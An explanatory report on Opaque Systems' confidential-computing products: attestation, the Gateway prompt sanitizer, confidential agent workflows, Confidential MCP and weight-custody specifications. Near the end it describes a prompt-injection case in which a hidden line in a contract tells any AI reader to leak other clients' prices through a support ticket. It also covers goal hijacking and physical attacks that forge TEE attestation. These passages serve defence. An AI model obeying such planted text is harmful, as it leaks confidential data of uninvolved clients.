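# Opaque Systems' confidential AI products for language models and agents

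## Confidential computing and Opaque's move from analytics to AI

Opaque Systems is a San Francisco company that sold software for working on sensitive data in the cloud without letting the cloud's operator read it. It began with database queries and machine learning, and from 2023 it moved to language models and then to AI agents, which are language models that take actions such as querying a database. The AI developer Anthropic acquired Opaque in October 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). Opaque is moving to close its business, according to a Japanese trade report (三村, 2026, *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得*).

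### Protecting data while a program uses it

Companies have long encrypted data on disk and as it crosses a network, but an ordinary program has to decrypt data into memory before it can sort, add or multiply it. Anyone who controls the machine can read that memory, such as an administrator at the cloud provider or an intruder with the same rights. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this problem by computing on data that stays encrypted throughout. However, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which later bought Opaque, judges it too immature to run AI models at the scale and speed they need.

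Confidential computing instead lets the program decrypt the data, but only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor or a whole virtual machine whose memory the operator should not be able to read or alter. The hardware shuts out everything else on the computer, including the operating system's kernel and the hypervisor, which is the software that runs several virtual machines on one server. It also disables debugging features that could expose or change what the program is doing. Software alone could not do this, because one piece of privileged software can undo what another has set up. Opaque's platform relied on AMD's version, Secure Encrypted Virtualization. According to AMD's *From Risk to Resilience* (2026), a white paper on its work with Opaque, each virtual machine has its own encryption key, and a dedicated security processor keeps those keys from the hypervisor.

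Isolation is of little use if the wrong program is running, so the hardware records what is running through a process called attestation. As the environment starts up, the hardware takes a measurement, which is a cryptographic fingerprint of the boot process, the operating system and the application. Any change to the code changes the fingerprint. The hardware then puts the measurements into a report and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip.

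The report goes to a verifier, a program that the data's owner runs or trusts. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with a pre-approved value. If both checks pass, a key-management service sends the decryption key to the environment, a step known as key release. An altered program produces a different measurement and gets no key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a variant in which the environment generates the keys itself, so they never exist outside it.

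A customer who uses all this still has to trust several parties. The chip maker must measure correctly and keep its signing keys secret, because an attacker with a leaked key could forge reports. Whoever wrote the approved code matters just as much, because a measurement identifies a program but doesn't show whether the program behaves well. If the approved code writes every prompt to a readable log, it will still pass attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that data owners be able to audit where their data goes inside the program. Without that, they are trusting whoever built the service. Whoever runs the verifier could add a bad program to the approved list. The cloud provider usually keeps administrative controls that let it shut down, copy or reconfigure machines, even if it cannot see into them.

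### Why language models need protected GPUs

Large language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor. A TEE on the main processor therefore protects only part of the process. The user's prompt, the answer and the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) all pass between the main processor and the GPU, and the GPU's own debugging tools, such as memory dumps, could reveal them.

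Newer GPUs, beginning with Nvidia's H100, can form a TEE. In one arrangement, the decryption key is available only inside the GPU, and the main processor passes along encrypted data that it cannot read. In the other, the main processor has its own TEE, where it decrypts the data and re-encrypts it before sending it to the GPU. The second arrangement needs two attested environments instead of one, but it lets ordinary software on the main processor prepare the data. Designers can also attach a GPU without these features to a TEE on the main processor. Running a model across many GPUs also raises the question of how to secure the links between them, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave out of their design.

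The slowdown is now modest. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Marcin Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured a 4 to 8 percent loss in throughput on H100 GPUs with protection on, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. On CPUs alone, throughput fell by less than 10 percent and latency grew by less than 20 percent. These figures are for running models and exclude any overhead from Opaque's own software.

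### Physical attacks and side channels

In the autumn of 2025, three academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat these protections cheaply. *Battering RAM* (Jesse De Meulemeester and colleagues, 2025) used about $50 of equipment against Intel and AMD processors. *WireTap* (Alex Seto and colleagues, 2025) and *TEE.fail* (Jalen Chuang and colleagues, 2025) needed less than $1,000. *TEE.fail* worked against the newer generation of servers that cloud companies use for confidential virtual machines, and it also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs.

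Most seriously, two of the teams extracted the secret keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. Anyone who holds such a key can sign a valid report for an environment that has no protection at all. The verifier will accept the signature and release the customer's decryption keys to that environment, so the damage is not confined to the server the attacker tampered with.

Intel and AMD replied that they did not design the products to resist attacks of this kind. Nvidia said physical security could reduce the risk. By their own account, the chip makers promise protection from administrators and intruders who reach the machine through software, but not from someone with physical access to it. A company that runs confidential virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud still relies on Microsoft's locks, guards and staff. The usual claim that "not even the cloud provider" can see the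 data therefore overstates the protection considerably. Physical attacks also matter to model developers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the research organisation RAND calls for TEEs with defences against physical attack at the two highest of its five security levels for model weights.

Side-channel attacks are an older problem and require no physical access. A side channel is any indirect trace, such as timing or the order in which a program accesses memory, that reveals something about data the attacker cannot read. The Next Platform, a computing news site, describes earlier experiments in which a hostile operating system tracked which pages of memory a protected program used. From that alone, it recovered hundreds of kilobytes of text from documents in a spellchecker and recognisable outlines of photographs from an image-processing program. Chip makers have since added defences,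 but a program whose memory accesses depend on secret data can still leak that data, and Opaque's founders started from this weakness.

### The research system behind the company

Opaque takes its name from a system that Zheng, Dave and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley presented in *Opaque* (2017). They built it on Spark SQL, the part of Apache Spark that answers database queries by spreading the work over many machines. The system ran queries inside Intel's early TEEs, then generally called enclaves, and added a second layer of protection by hiding the pattern of memory and network accesses.

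The researchers explain why in their slides, using a small medical table. A hospital stores six encrypted patient records in the cloud and asks how many patients have each disease. To count them, the system sends records with the same disease to the same place. An observer cannot read the records but can see that four went to one place and two to another. If it is public knowledge that diabetes is twice as common as cancer, the observer can infer that the two patients in the smaller group have cancer.

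Their remedy was to make the computation oblivious, which Zheng and colleagues define informally as having the same memory and network accesses for any input of the same size. For the counting query, the system first sorts the records by disease, using a method whose steps do not depend on the data. Each machine then scans its share. Since a group may span two machines, they exchange partial counts for the records at the boundary. In a second scan, every machine writes one row for each row it reads, mostly dummies, so the observer cannot tell where a group ends. A final oblivious sort separates the real totals from the dummies.

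Sorting this way is slow, and much of the paper's contribution is in sorting less often. If a query also filters by age, for instance, the system can mark the unwanted rows instead of removing them at once, so that one sort serves both the filter and the count. It can also treat some tables, such as a price list of medicines, as public and apply the oblivious methods only to sensitive tables and anything computed from them. This planning made queries two to five times faster.

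Two other design choices addressed concerns that the company later took up. The researchers moved query planning from the cloud to the customer's side, because a dishonest cloud provider could otherwise change the job. They also added a check that lets the customer confirm that nobody tampered with the result. The oblivious mode still left the query plan and the size of each intermediate result visible. A third mode hid those sizes by padding the results to a fixed size, but ran even more slowly. According to The Next Platform, none of the modes concealed which query the customer was running.

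| Protection | Speed compared with ordinary Spark SQL |
|---|---|
| Encryption and integrity checks | From 52% faster to 3.3 times slower |
| The same, with access patterns hidden | 1.6 to 46 times overhead |

On a cluster of five machines with a million records, three standard benchmark queries ran 21 to 45 times slower, near the top of the second range. Part of the slowdown came from the hardware, because Intel's enclaves of the time had only 128 megabytes of fast protected memory and the processor had to re-encrypt everything that overflowed. Opaque was still much faster than earlier systems that also hid access patterns. On PageRank, a standard calculation on networks of links, it ran about 2,300 times faster than GraphSC, a specialised system.

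The version that the team later released on GitHub did not provide all the guarantees described in the paper. It omitted the oblivious mode and the check on results, its attestation code was incomplete, and the researchers labelled it an alpha preview unfit for production.

### MC2, the founders and the founding date

The research grew into MC2 ("Multiparty Collaboration and Coopetition"), a wider open-source project at Berkeley's RISELab, a computer science laboratory. According to the MC2 Project's *A Platform for Secure Analytics and Machine Learning*, the project aimed to let users send confidential work to the cloud without exposing unencrypted data to the provider, and to let several owners analyse their combined data without showing it to one another. For example, two banks might look for fraud across both their customer lists. Besides the encrypted query system, MC2 includes software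 for jointly training XGBoost models, a popular kind of decision-tree model, and some tools that use cryptography instead of special hardware.

Five people from the laboratory founded the company: professors Raluca Ada Popa and Ion Stoica; Wenting Zheng, first author of the 2017 paper; and graduate students Rishabh Poddar and Chester Leung. An early flyer from Opaque Systems lists Poddar as chief executive, Popa as president and Stoica as an adviser and director, and describes the company's business as commercialising MC2.

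Sources differ on when Opaque was founded. BigDATAwire's *Keeping Data Private and Secure with Agentic AI* (2025), which draws on an interview with Leung, gives 2021, while Channel Post MEA's *OPAQUE Acquires Cryptographic AI Technology from TII* gives 2019. The company may have existed for two years before announcing itself, though neither article mentions this. It was in business by July 2021, when it disclosed its first investment round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Intel leads $9.5M round for secure analytics startup Opaque Systems* (2021). Intel, whose enclaves the Berkeley system had used, led the round through its venture arm. A further $22 million followed in June 2022.

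By then the company was already advertising "analytics and AI", but the AI was limited to older kinds of machine learning. Opaque Systems' July 2022 presentation, *Enabling Learning on Confidential Data*, shows a platform where customers create clusters of machines, set policies for how the data can be used, and run SQL queries or train models such as XGBoost on encrypted records from one or more owners.

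### The turn to language models in 2023

Opaque spoke at the first Confidential Computing Summit, in San Francisco on 29 June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's public release. Shortly before the event, it announced two additions to its platform, which VentureBeat reported largely in the company's own words. The first was a data clean room, a shared workspace where organisations analyse their combined data without revealing their records to each other. This was close to what MC2 had always done. The second was new to Opaque and supported training, fine-tuning and running large language models inside TEEs. Opaque had optimised this support for Microsoft's Azure cloud.

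Jay Harel, Opaque's vice-president of product, gave three reasons why customers needed confidential computing for language models. Providers of language models can see users' questions, which may contain proprietary code or personal details. Providers also keep data for training, so confidential material accumulates in one place and becomes a target. And a company that wants to adapt a proprietary model to its business must either give its data to the model's owner, which exposes the data, or get the owner to install the model on the company's premises, which exposes the model. Harel argued that if the data and the model were both inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), one firm could train a specialised model and another could use it without either seeing what belonged to the other.

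Harel also told VentureBeat that the model, the prompt and its context "remain encrypted during training and while running inference". This is imprecise, because a TEE has to decrypt all of them to compute, though it prevents anyone outside from reading them while it does. The announcement included no measurements or outside test.

The first of Harel's worries was the hardest for Opaque's existing technology to address. A TEE protects a prompt only while the prompt is inside it, and a company that wanted to use ChatGPT had to send its prompts to a model on someone else's machines. In 2023 Opaque launched its first product for this problem, OpaquePrompts, which removed sensitive details from prompts before they were sent to the model. Opaque later renamed it Opaque Gateway.

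## Opaque Gateway: removing sensitive data from prompts

LangChain (2023), which makes a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, described several users who needed to keep data from outside model providers. One startup had built software that summarises stored documents, but a prospective customer, a law firm, did not trust outside providers with its legal papers. A large bank wanted to automate risk assessments that draw on documents it could not share in readable form.

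Providers' own policies did little to reassure such customers. According to Opaque Systems' 2023 launch notice, *Announcing OpaquePrompts*, Anthropic at the time kept Claude prompts for at least 30 days by default, and Google could keep activity on its Bard chatbot for up to three years. OpenAI trained its models on what people typed into ChatGPT, though it had stopped training on data that developers sent through its API. With OpaquePrompts, a customer would not have to depend on these policies.

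The product was first called PromptGuard, the name LangChain's code used before a code change replaced it with OpaquePrompts. In September 2023 LangChain and Opaque announced an integration that let developers add the service to an existing application by changing one line of code. In March 2024 Opaque opened early access to Gateway, which kept the sanitizing service and added functions for companies that put their own documents into prompts. Developers still installed it under the old name, `opaqueprompts`.

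### How a prompt passes through the service

In the example in Opaque Systems' *Quickstart*, John Smith calls his friend Sarah Jane on 213-456-7098 and asks her to meet him in San Francisco. The service finds four sensitive details in the sentence and replaces them with placeholders. John Smith becomes PERSON_2, Sarah Jane PERSON_1, the phone number PHONE_NUMBER_1 and the city LOCATION_1. It leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so a model can still tell who called whom and why.

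The model might then answer that PERSON_1 and PERSON_2 will be meeting in LOCATION_1. The application passes this answer back to the service, which restores the original names: "Sarah Jane and John Smith will be meeting in San Francisco".

The service gives the application a block of scrambled text along with the sanitized prompt. The sample block decodes to a list that pairs each placeholder with an encrypted original. The application sends the block back with the model's answer, so the service apparently doesn't need to store the originals between the two calls.

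| Step | Where it happens |
|---|---|
| Assemble the prompt from the question, retrieved documents and earlier conversation | Customer's application |
| Find sensitive items and replace them with placeholders | Opaque's TEE |
| Send the sanitized prompt and receive the answer | Customer's application and the model provider |
| Put the originals back | Opaque's TEE |
| Show the answer to the user | Customer's application |

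This is the arrangement in LangChain's code, where the application itself calls the model. In the fuller version that Opaque advertised in 2024, Gateway sat between the company's data and the model and forwarded the prompt. In both versions the model runs outside Opaque's TEE.

The customer's application is also outside the TEE, and it handles the original text before the prompt is sanitized and after the sensitive data is restored in the response. If the application logs that text, it can undo much of the benefit of sanitizing. LangChain warns developers that its monitoring tool, LangSmith, will save the original prompt unless they set it to hide inputs and outputs, even when the model provider receives only the sanitized version.

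### Logs, compression and access rules

In insideHPC's *Opaque Systems Extends Confidential Computing to Augmented Language Model Implementations*, Aaron Fulkerson, by then Opaque's chief executive, compared Gateway to a network firewall for data. A customer's administrator could also open a report showing what data went to and from the model, which prompts employees were sending and which answers were poor. Opaque also advertised an audit trail, with signatures from the processor's manufacturer, that a company could show to a regulator. The reports help a company improve its system, but they also show sensitive prompts to more of its employees. Fulkerson did not explain how Gateway limited that.

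To save money, Gateway shortened each prompt before sending it, using a LLaMA language model that ran inside the protected environment. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a short word. Fulkerson said the compression did not reduce accuracy. He also expected token prices to fall rapidly, which would reduce the savings.

Gateway also restricted which documents employees could see when they used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Gateway received the user's identity with the prompt and removed retrieved material the user had no right to see. Fulkerson described the access rules as "non-deterministic", meaning that an AI model made the judgement. This helps when documents come from many systems with different permissions, but a model can misjudge a case that a fixed rule would get right.

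### What attestation covers and what detection covers

Opaque promised that it could not read prompts sent through Gateway, and that the model provider would not see the sensitive details in them. Attestation supports only the first promise.

Opaque Systems' *Confidential computing background* gives a fairly complete account of that promise. An ordinary encrypted web connection shows the customer which company runs the server. Gateway used attested TLS, in which the signed attestation report also identifies the key for the connection. The customer's software could therefore check that the connection ended inside the protected environment, where Opaque's staff could not read the traffic.

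Customers still had to take some of this on trust. According to the package description at Socket, a software security company, the client software used Microsoft's attestation service to check reports for containers running in Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft both hosted Gateway and judged whether it was genuine. In 2024 Opaque planned to release Gateway as open source, according to DBTA's *Opaque Gateway Infuses Security at the Core of GenAI with Confidential Computing*. But a June 2025 copy of Opaque Systems' public repository holds only the client library and its documentation, so outsiders could not read the code that handled the prompts.

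Hiding sensitive data from the model provider depends entirely on the detector finding each item. The protections described above don't ensure that it will, and a detector that misses a name will still pass attestation.

Opaque Systems' *Overview* lists sixteen types of data that the detector looked for, including names, dates, locations, phone numbers and bank account numbers. The detector supported only English and recognised only American driving licences and passports. Employers, salaries, illnesses and trade secrets are not on the list, though customers could ask for other types and, in Gateway, supply their own dictionaries.

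The service mishandled even listed items in the demonstration that LangChain published in 2023, which used an invented paragraph of personal details about a man named John Doe. The service removed his nationality and religion but left in his "leaning towards the Democratic party". It labelled his passport number as a date and his medical licence as a driving licence. It also gave "John Doe" and "John" different placeholders, so a model might take them for two people. The wrong labels did not expose the numbers to the provider, but they gave the model false information. These errors come from a single early sample and don't establish how often the service failed.

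### The investor in the brochure

Information that identifies someone without being a name or account number is harder to remove. Opaque's own brochure, *The Impact of LLMs on Data Privacy*, gives an example in which a financial adviser's software sends a prompt requesting tax strategies for Tracy Garcia. The prompt includes her record: an account number, an address in San Diego, a portfolio of $1.5 million, and preferences for eco-friendly investments and tax-deferred accounts. Gateway replaces her name, account number and address but leaves the $1.5 million and the interest in tax-deferred accounts.

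Those two facts would not identify Garcia, since a great many Americans fit them. But her record in the brochure ends in an ellipsis, and a real client file would also include her age, employer, family and individual holdings. Even if every name and number were detected, a few of those details together could identify her, particularly to a provider that knows which advisory firm sent the prompt and so has only that firm's clients to consider.

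Removing the remaining facts would protect Garcia better, but without the size of her portfolio, the model could offer only generic tax tips. The address placeholder already makes the advice less useful, because it hides that she lives in California, and state taxes should affect the answer.

The brochure's example is also inconsistent. The sanitized prompt no longer mentions eco-friendly investments, but the model's answer recommends a "green ETF", a fund of environmentally friendly shares. Either the designer shortened the prompt to fit the page, or the model recommended a green fund by chance.

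Sanitization can therefore change the response an application receives, although Opaque Systems' *Introduction* says the response is the same as it would be without sanitization. That claim is plausible when the model only has to copy a name from the question into the answer, as with John Smith and Sarah Jane. It fails whenever the answer depends on what the placeholder hides, for example when the model has to count the days between two dates or apply a state's tax rules.

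### Evidence from a similar gateway

Opaque does not appear to have published error rates for its detector. The closest evidence comes from a research system with much the same design. *Portcullis* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, describes a gateway built at ByteDance. The gateway masks sensitive data in prompts inside an Intel TEE, sends the masked prompts to an outside model and restores the original data in the answer. Unlike Opaque's service, it keeps the list of originals in its own protected memory.

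The researchers tested four detectors on a public dataset with labeled personal information and on the archive of emails from the energy company Enron. They compared the results with Hide-and-Seek, an earlier masking system.

| Detector | Sensitive material missed, labelled dataset | Sensitive material missed, Enron emails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text patterns | 79% | 31% |
| Matching against a database of known items | 63% | 0.9% |
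| Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft | 27% | 4.3% |
| BERT-NER, a machine-learning model | 11% | 2.2% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 22% | 45% |

The database method did so well on the Enron emails because the researchers had used a database to define which items were sensitive. This is encouraging for a company that can give a gateway a list of its customers, but the same method missed most of the personal data in the other collection. Even the best detector missed about one item in nine there. At that rate, a bank sending thousands of prompts a day would expose customer details every day. Portcullis can run its detectors in sequence, which should catch more, but Zhan and colleagues measured each detector's accuracy separately.

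They also compared the model's answers to masked and unmasked prompts by scoring how much the wording overlapped, where 1 means identical word use. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the average score was about 0.75 on the labelled dataset and above 0.95 on the Enron emails. Some of the difference in wording may be ordinary variation, since a model can word the same answer in several ways. The score does not measure whether either answer was correct.

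The speed results were better. Masking and restoring added about 37 milliseconds to a model call of 2.7 seconds, or 1.3 percent, while Hide-and-Seek took about 3.5 seconds for the same work. Running in a TEE slowed the masking by less than 10 percent. The delay was short partly because the gateway ran its slow detectors in the background and stored items it had already found, so it might be slower when most names are new. Starting a protected instance took roughly 40 to 90 seconds, compared with 5 to 18 without protection.

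These figures describe Portcullis and its detectors, and Opaque's service may have done better or worse. Still, they suggest that a gateway of this kind can be fast, and that its main weakness is missing some sensitive data.

### The launch claims

Opaque Systems said at Gateway's launch that customers reported "up to a 5x faster time to first value" and 27 percent lower costs, with a "negligible performance hit". "Time to first value" is how long a project takes to produce something useful. SiliconANGLE attributed the figures to early testing among Opaque's customers.

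Opaque did not explain how it got these numbers, including how many customers it had asked, what they had used before or which costs it had counted. Gateway was only entering early access, so few companies could have used it for long, and "up to" means that five times was the best case. The announcement does not link the 27 percent to prompt compression, though compression could lower a bill.

The claim of a negligible slowdown is more plausible for sanitization, given the results for Portcullis, than for compression, which required Gateway to run a second language model before the main one could start. A shorter prompt would recover some of that time, but Opaque gave no measurements to show whether the remaining slowdown was negligible.

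### Whether Gateway was still on sale

In June 2025 Opaque's public repository still directed developers to Gateway and described the package as "still in development". A year later the documentation was still online, with its technical overview still marked "coming soon". PyPI, the main public index of Python software, listed both `opaqueprompts` and the older `promptguard` in May 2026. None of this shows that the service was still running or accepting new customers, because packages and web pages often stay online after a product is discontinued.

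Opaque had probably stopped selling Gateway as a separate product by May 2026, but it is unclear when. An unofficial copy of the company's website from that month promotes an Agent Studio for designing AI workflows and a Confidential Runtime for running them, and Gateway's name appears in a customer's testimonial. The newer products covered whole workflows, including document retrieval and agents, while Gateway had handled the text passing to and from a model.

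## Running retrieval, agents and models inside attested hardware

Opaque's later platform moved the document search, the application and the model itself into TEEs, beginning with Confidential Agents for RAG. Enterprise AI World's *OPAQUE Systems Secures Auditable Agentic AI Workflows* describes the product as ready-made workflows for agents that retrieve documents and act on them. Opaque built it from two existing tools, LangChain's LangGraph and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. LangGraph lets developers arrange an agent's work as connected steps. NeMo Guardrails checks what enters and leaves each step against rules that the customer writes in the Colang language.

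In October 2025 Opaque launched Opaque Studio, a drag-and-drop editor for building such workflows. It too used LangGraph, according to SiliconANGLE's *Opaque introduces confidential AI platform with end-to-end privacy and compliance guarantees* (2025), and a separate engine called the Confidential Runtime ran the finished workflows. A customer who had written agents in another framework could skip Studio and give the runtime a signed container, a package holding a program and the software it depends on. The platform ran in the customer's own Azure or Google Cloud account, but it needed a new cluster there because Opaque did not support installing it on confidential machines the customer already had.

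### A question about a commission

In January 2025 BigDATAwire reported that Opaque was helping the software company ServiceNow build a help-desk agent to explain to sales representatives how their commissions were calculated. If a representative asks why her commission fell last quarter, the agent has to read contract values and private financial data to answer. Opaque's product pages and summit slides describe what should happen before, during and after such a query, though ServiceNow's set-up may differ.

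According to Opaque's *Run AI workloads on your most sensitive data*, attestation measures the processors and GPUs, the virtual machines, Kubernetes (software that spreads containers across machines) and Opaque's own programs and settings. The workflow starts only if attestation succeeds, and key release then gives it access to the contract data. A sample record in slides by Opaque (2026) also fixes the container's environment variables, command-line arguments and attached storage, so attestation fails if any of them change. Otherwise, an administrator could run the approved program unchanged but with a setting that makes it log every question.

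The platform enforces the customer's policies while the workflow runs. A policy might limit the workflow to the contract and commission tables, or to a particular model and a few tools. In Opaque's sample, all the container's network traffic passes through a proxy that requires attestation from the other side on chosen ports. The TEE itself prevents anyone from opening a command line in the container or reading its logs, so a Kubernetes administrator cannot lift the restriction. The sample also lists console access to the virtual machine as enabled, but doesn't explain who could use it.

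If one agent gathers the pay data and another writes the reply, the customer can attach a guardrail to what passes between them. Policies did not extend to agents in separate workflows, where only the guardrails on each agent applied.

Afterwards the platform produces a signed record of which workflow ran, who ran it and which tools the agents used. Opaque Systems says the log never stores the query, the retrieved data or the model's answer. Yet on its Confidential Agents page, the company says customers can "track prompts, decisions, and outputs" through audit logs. Leaving the text out improves privacy but makes the log less useful in a dispute. If the sales representative complains that the agent misled her, an auditor could confirm that the approved workflow ran and used the right tools, but couldn't check what the agent told her.

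The sample record comes from AMD processors in Microsoft's cloud. It also has a section for an Nvidia GPU, but a footnote marks that section as illustrative.

### When the model runs somewhere else

All of this assumes that the model also runs inside the TEE. Opaque could run open models there, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Many companies prefer proprietary models, and the slides list Azure OpenAI and Anthropic as "trusted services", separate from the parts that run in TEEs. The prompt is encrypted on its way to such a service, but the provider decrypts it on its own servers, which the customer's attestation does not cover.

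For this case Opaque offered redaction before the call, which, like Gateway, protects only what the detector finds. Redaction also works poorly for the commission question. The service can replace the names of the representative and her clients, but the model needs the contract values and rates to work out the commission, so those figures would go to the provider. A designer could instead do the arithmetic inside the TEE and use the outside model only to word the explanation. Opaque's claim that customers get "full data fidelity" without masking therefore holds for models inside the TEE, but it holds for outside models only if the customer is willing to show them the data.

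Document stores have the same problem. A customer could connect an existing search service such as Azure AI Search, but Opaque Systems acknowledged that the platform's guarantees would not cover that service, because it runs outside the TEE and is unattested.

### Fixed rules and guardrails

In its 2026 slides, Opaque divided the platform into two products. Confidential Core runs containers and workflows in TEEs and produces the evidence, so it appears to be largely Studio and the Confidential Runtime under a new name. Agent Control was meant to "control what agents do — not what they say", using signed agent identities and fixed rules on actions. Opaque described it as "built on AGT — the open standard you already use".

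Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) in April 2026. In Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), the toolkit's creator, Imran Siddique, calls it an open-source project that Microsoft hoped to hand to a foundation, so calling it a "standard" was premature. Siddique had joined Opaque as chief platform officer by June. Opaque's Agent Control also differs in name from Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a policy layer for the toolkit.

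The toolkit intercepts each action an agent tries to take, such as sending an email or running a query, and checks it against written rules before allowing it. Microsoft reports that 99 percent of checks add less than 0.1 milliseconds of delay. Each agent also has a cryptographic identity, so other software can verify which agent is making a request. Opaque extended this with Agent Manifest, a signed description of what an agent is, what it may access, who approved it and which policies apply. Software can then reject an altered agent presented as the approved one.

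A fixed rule might let the commission agent read the contract table but not change it, or forbid it to send email outside the company. The same request always gets the same result, and a security team can read the rule in advance. Guardrails often have to interpret language. One that blocks sensitive topics, for example, usually uses a language model to decide what a message is about. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* argues for fixed checks because a model can interpret guardrails inconsistently. An attacker can also look for wording that gets past a guardrail.

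But a fixed rule takes very little account of content. A rule that lets an agent reply to sales representatives will also allow a reply that reveals a colleague's pay, which a guardrail might catch. Companies will probably need both guardrails and fixed rules, with the rules covering the actions that could do the most damage. The toolkit itself also uses a classifier that assesses the intent behind a request, to counter "goal hijacking", in which an attacker diverts an agent from its task.

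### Confidential MCP and TRACE

The toolkit has a weakness that TEEs can address. It runs as Python software between the agent and its tools, with no operating-system-level protection, according to the guide *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*. Someone who controls the machine could replace the rules after approval, change a decision in memory or forge the log.

Confidential MCP moves the check into a TEE. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common format for agents' requests to tools such as databases and email. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, published by the open-source project behind the software, describes how Confidential MCP works. The agent sends its requests to a gateway instead of to the tools. When the gateway starts, the hardware measures its code, its configuration and its rules, which the customer writes in a policy language called Cedar. The gateway then allows each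 request, blocks it or removes part of it, and records the decision in a log whose entries are chained so that later changes can be detected. At the end of a session, the gateway signs a record that an outsider can check without trusting the company running the agent.

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, sets the format of these records. The sample record in AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* is for a payments agent that made three tool calls. It identifies the hardware, the rules and the model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and includes a fingerprint of the model's weights. If the agent calls Claude on Anthropic's servers, the customer's TEE cannot measure those weights, so the customer would have to trust Anthropic that the fingerprint is correct.

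Opaque presented these pieces together at its summit in June 2026, but they were at different stages of development.

| Component | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential Core | Runs workloads in TEEs and produces evidence | In the 2026 slides, without a release date |
| Agent Control | Applies fixed rules to agents' actions | In the 2026 slides, without a release date |
| OPAQUE 3.0 | New version of the whole platform | Announced in June 2026, with general availability planned for July |
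| Agent Manifest | Gives each agent a signed identity | Open-source alpha release |
| Confidential MCP | Checks tool calls inside a TEE | Open-source developer preview from June 2026 |
| TRACE | Sets a format for signed records | Draft specification from June 2026 |

Opaque's June press release (Opaque, 2026) does not use the names Confidential Core or Agent Control, and it is unclear whether version 3.0 met its July date. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute backed TRACE, and the Linux Foundation had taken over its stewardship by late August (Mboizi, 2026, *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*).

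In its press release, Opaque described Confidential MCP as "running inside OPAQUE's confidential runtime". In the project's June release, *cMCP*, the code for getting attestation from that runtime was a stub marked "not yet implemented". The gateway could still use AMD's or Intel's attestation directly, so the press release was not necessarily wrong, but it implied a closer integration between the two products than existed. A later version of the project's description no longer lists Opaque's runtime in its table of supported hardware.

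Outsiders can run the gateway on an ordinary laptop in a software mode, which signs its records but offers no hardware proof. Before version 0.4.0, that mode could leave the gateway open to other machines on the network without a password. According to Siddique's *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (2026), by late July the developers had checked the verifier against real evidence from an AMD machine in Azure and an Intel machine in Google's cloud. They had not yet added support for confidential GPUs.

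### What a signed record proves

A valid record is good evidence that a particular gateway ran with particular rules and made the decisions listed. With an ordinary log, an auditor has to trust whoever kept it. Here, the company could not change the rules or the log unnoticed without defeating the hardware, for instance with a physical attack.

The record covers only requests that pass through the gateway. An agent with its own password and network route to a database could bypass the gateway, so the customer has to close those routes. The tool also runs outside the TEE, and attestation did not yet cover its response. Someone reading a record should also check which mode the gateway was in. In "advisory" mode, which is useful for testing rules, it logs violations but lets the requests proceed.

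Siddique acknowledges that even a complete record cannot show that the rules were sensible. If a company lets its commission agent read everyone's salary, the hardware will still attest that policy, even though it is a bad one. The record also cannot show that an answer is correct, because the agent might open the right contracts, obey every rule and still apply last year's commission rate.

Malicious documents are a more serious problem, because the harm can look like normal work. Suppose a client hides a line in a contract telling any AI that reads it to copy other clients' prices into a support ticket the client can see. The TEE does not help, because the document arrives as legitimate data and the attacker never touches the machine. If the agent is permitted to read those prices and open tickets, the gateway will allow the request and sign a record of it. The record could help investigators,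 though it would show the tool and the decision rather than the text of the ticket.

Opaque Systems overstated its protection when it said that its platform "prevents prompt injection", an attack in which malicious text misleads an agent. Guardrails may catch some of this text, and fixed rules limit what a misled agent can do. For example, an agent without permission to open tickets cannot leak prices through one, however persuasive the text is, but it can still do harm within the permissions it has.

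### Protecting a model from its user

The products described so far protect a customer's data. In September 2026 Opaque released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification that protects a model's weights from the customer running it. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that AI developers face growing pressure to supply valuable models to customers who insist on using their own infrastructure. Once the weights leave the developer's servers, the developer can forbid copying by contract but has no technical means of enforcing the ban.

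Under the specification, the developer signs the conditions for using the model and supplies encrypted weights. When the customer's protected program starts, it requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, which prevents anyone from reusing an old attestation report. The CPU then produces evidence that ties the challenge to a measurement of the running program and to a key for secure delivery. If the developer requires it, the GPU also produces such evidence.

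The broker verifies the signatures and the certificates behind them, then checks that the certificates haven't been revoked and that the evidence is fresh. If every check passes, it seals the decryption key so that only that program can open it. Otherwise it sends no key. The developer can also withdraw access later, presumably by refusing the next request, but that could not recover weights that someone had already copied.

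Opaque said it had run this exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Azure and Google Cloud. Outsiders could not repeat those runs with the public demo. Pogorelec found that the demo runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying suite of 91 conformance checks also uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing all 91 shows that the code follows the protocol's logic, but a developer would have to test it on the intended machines to learn whether the protection works there.

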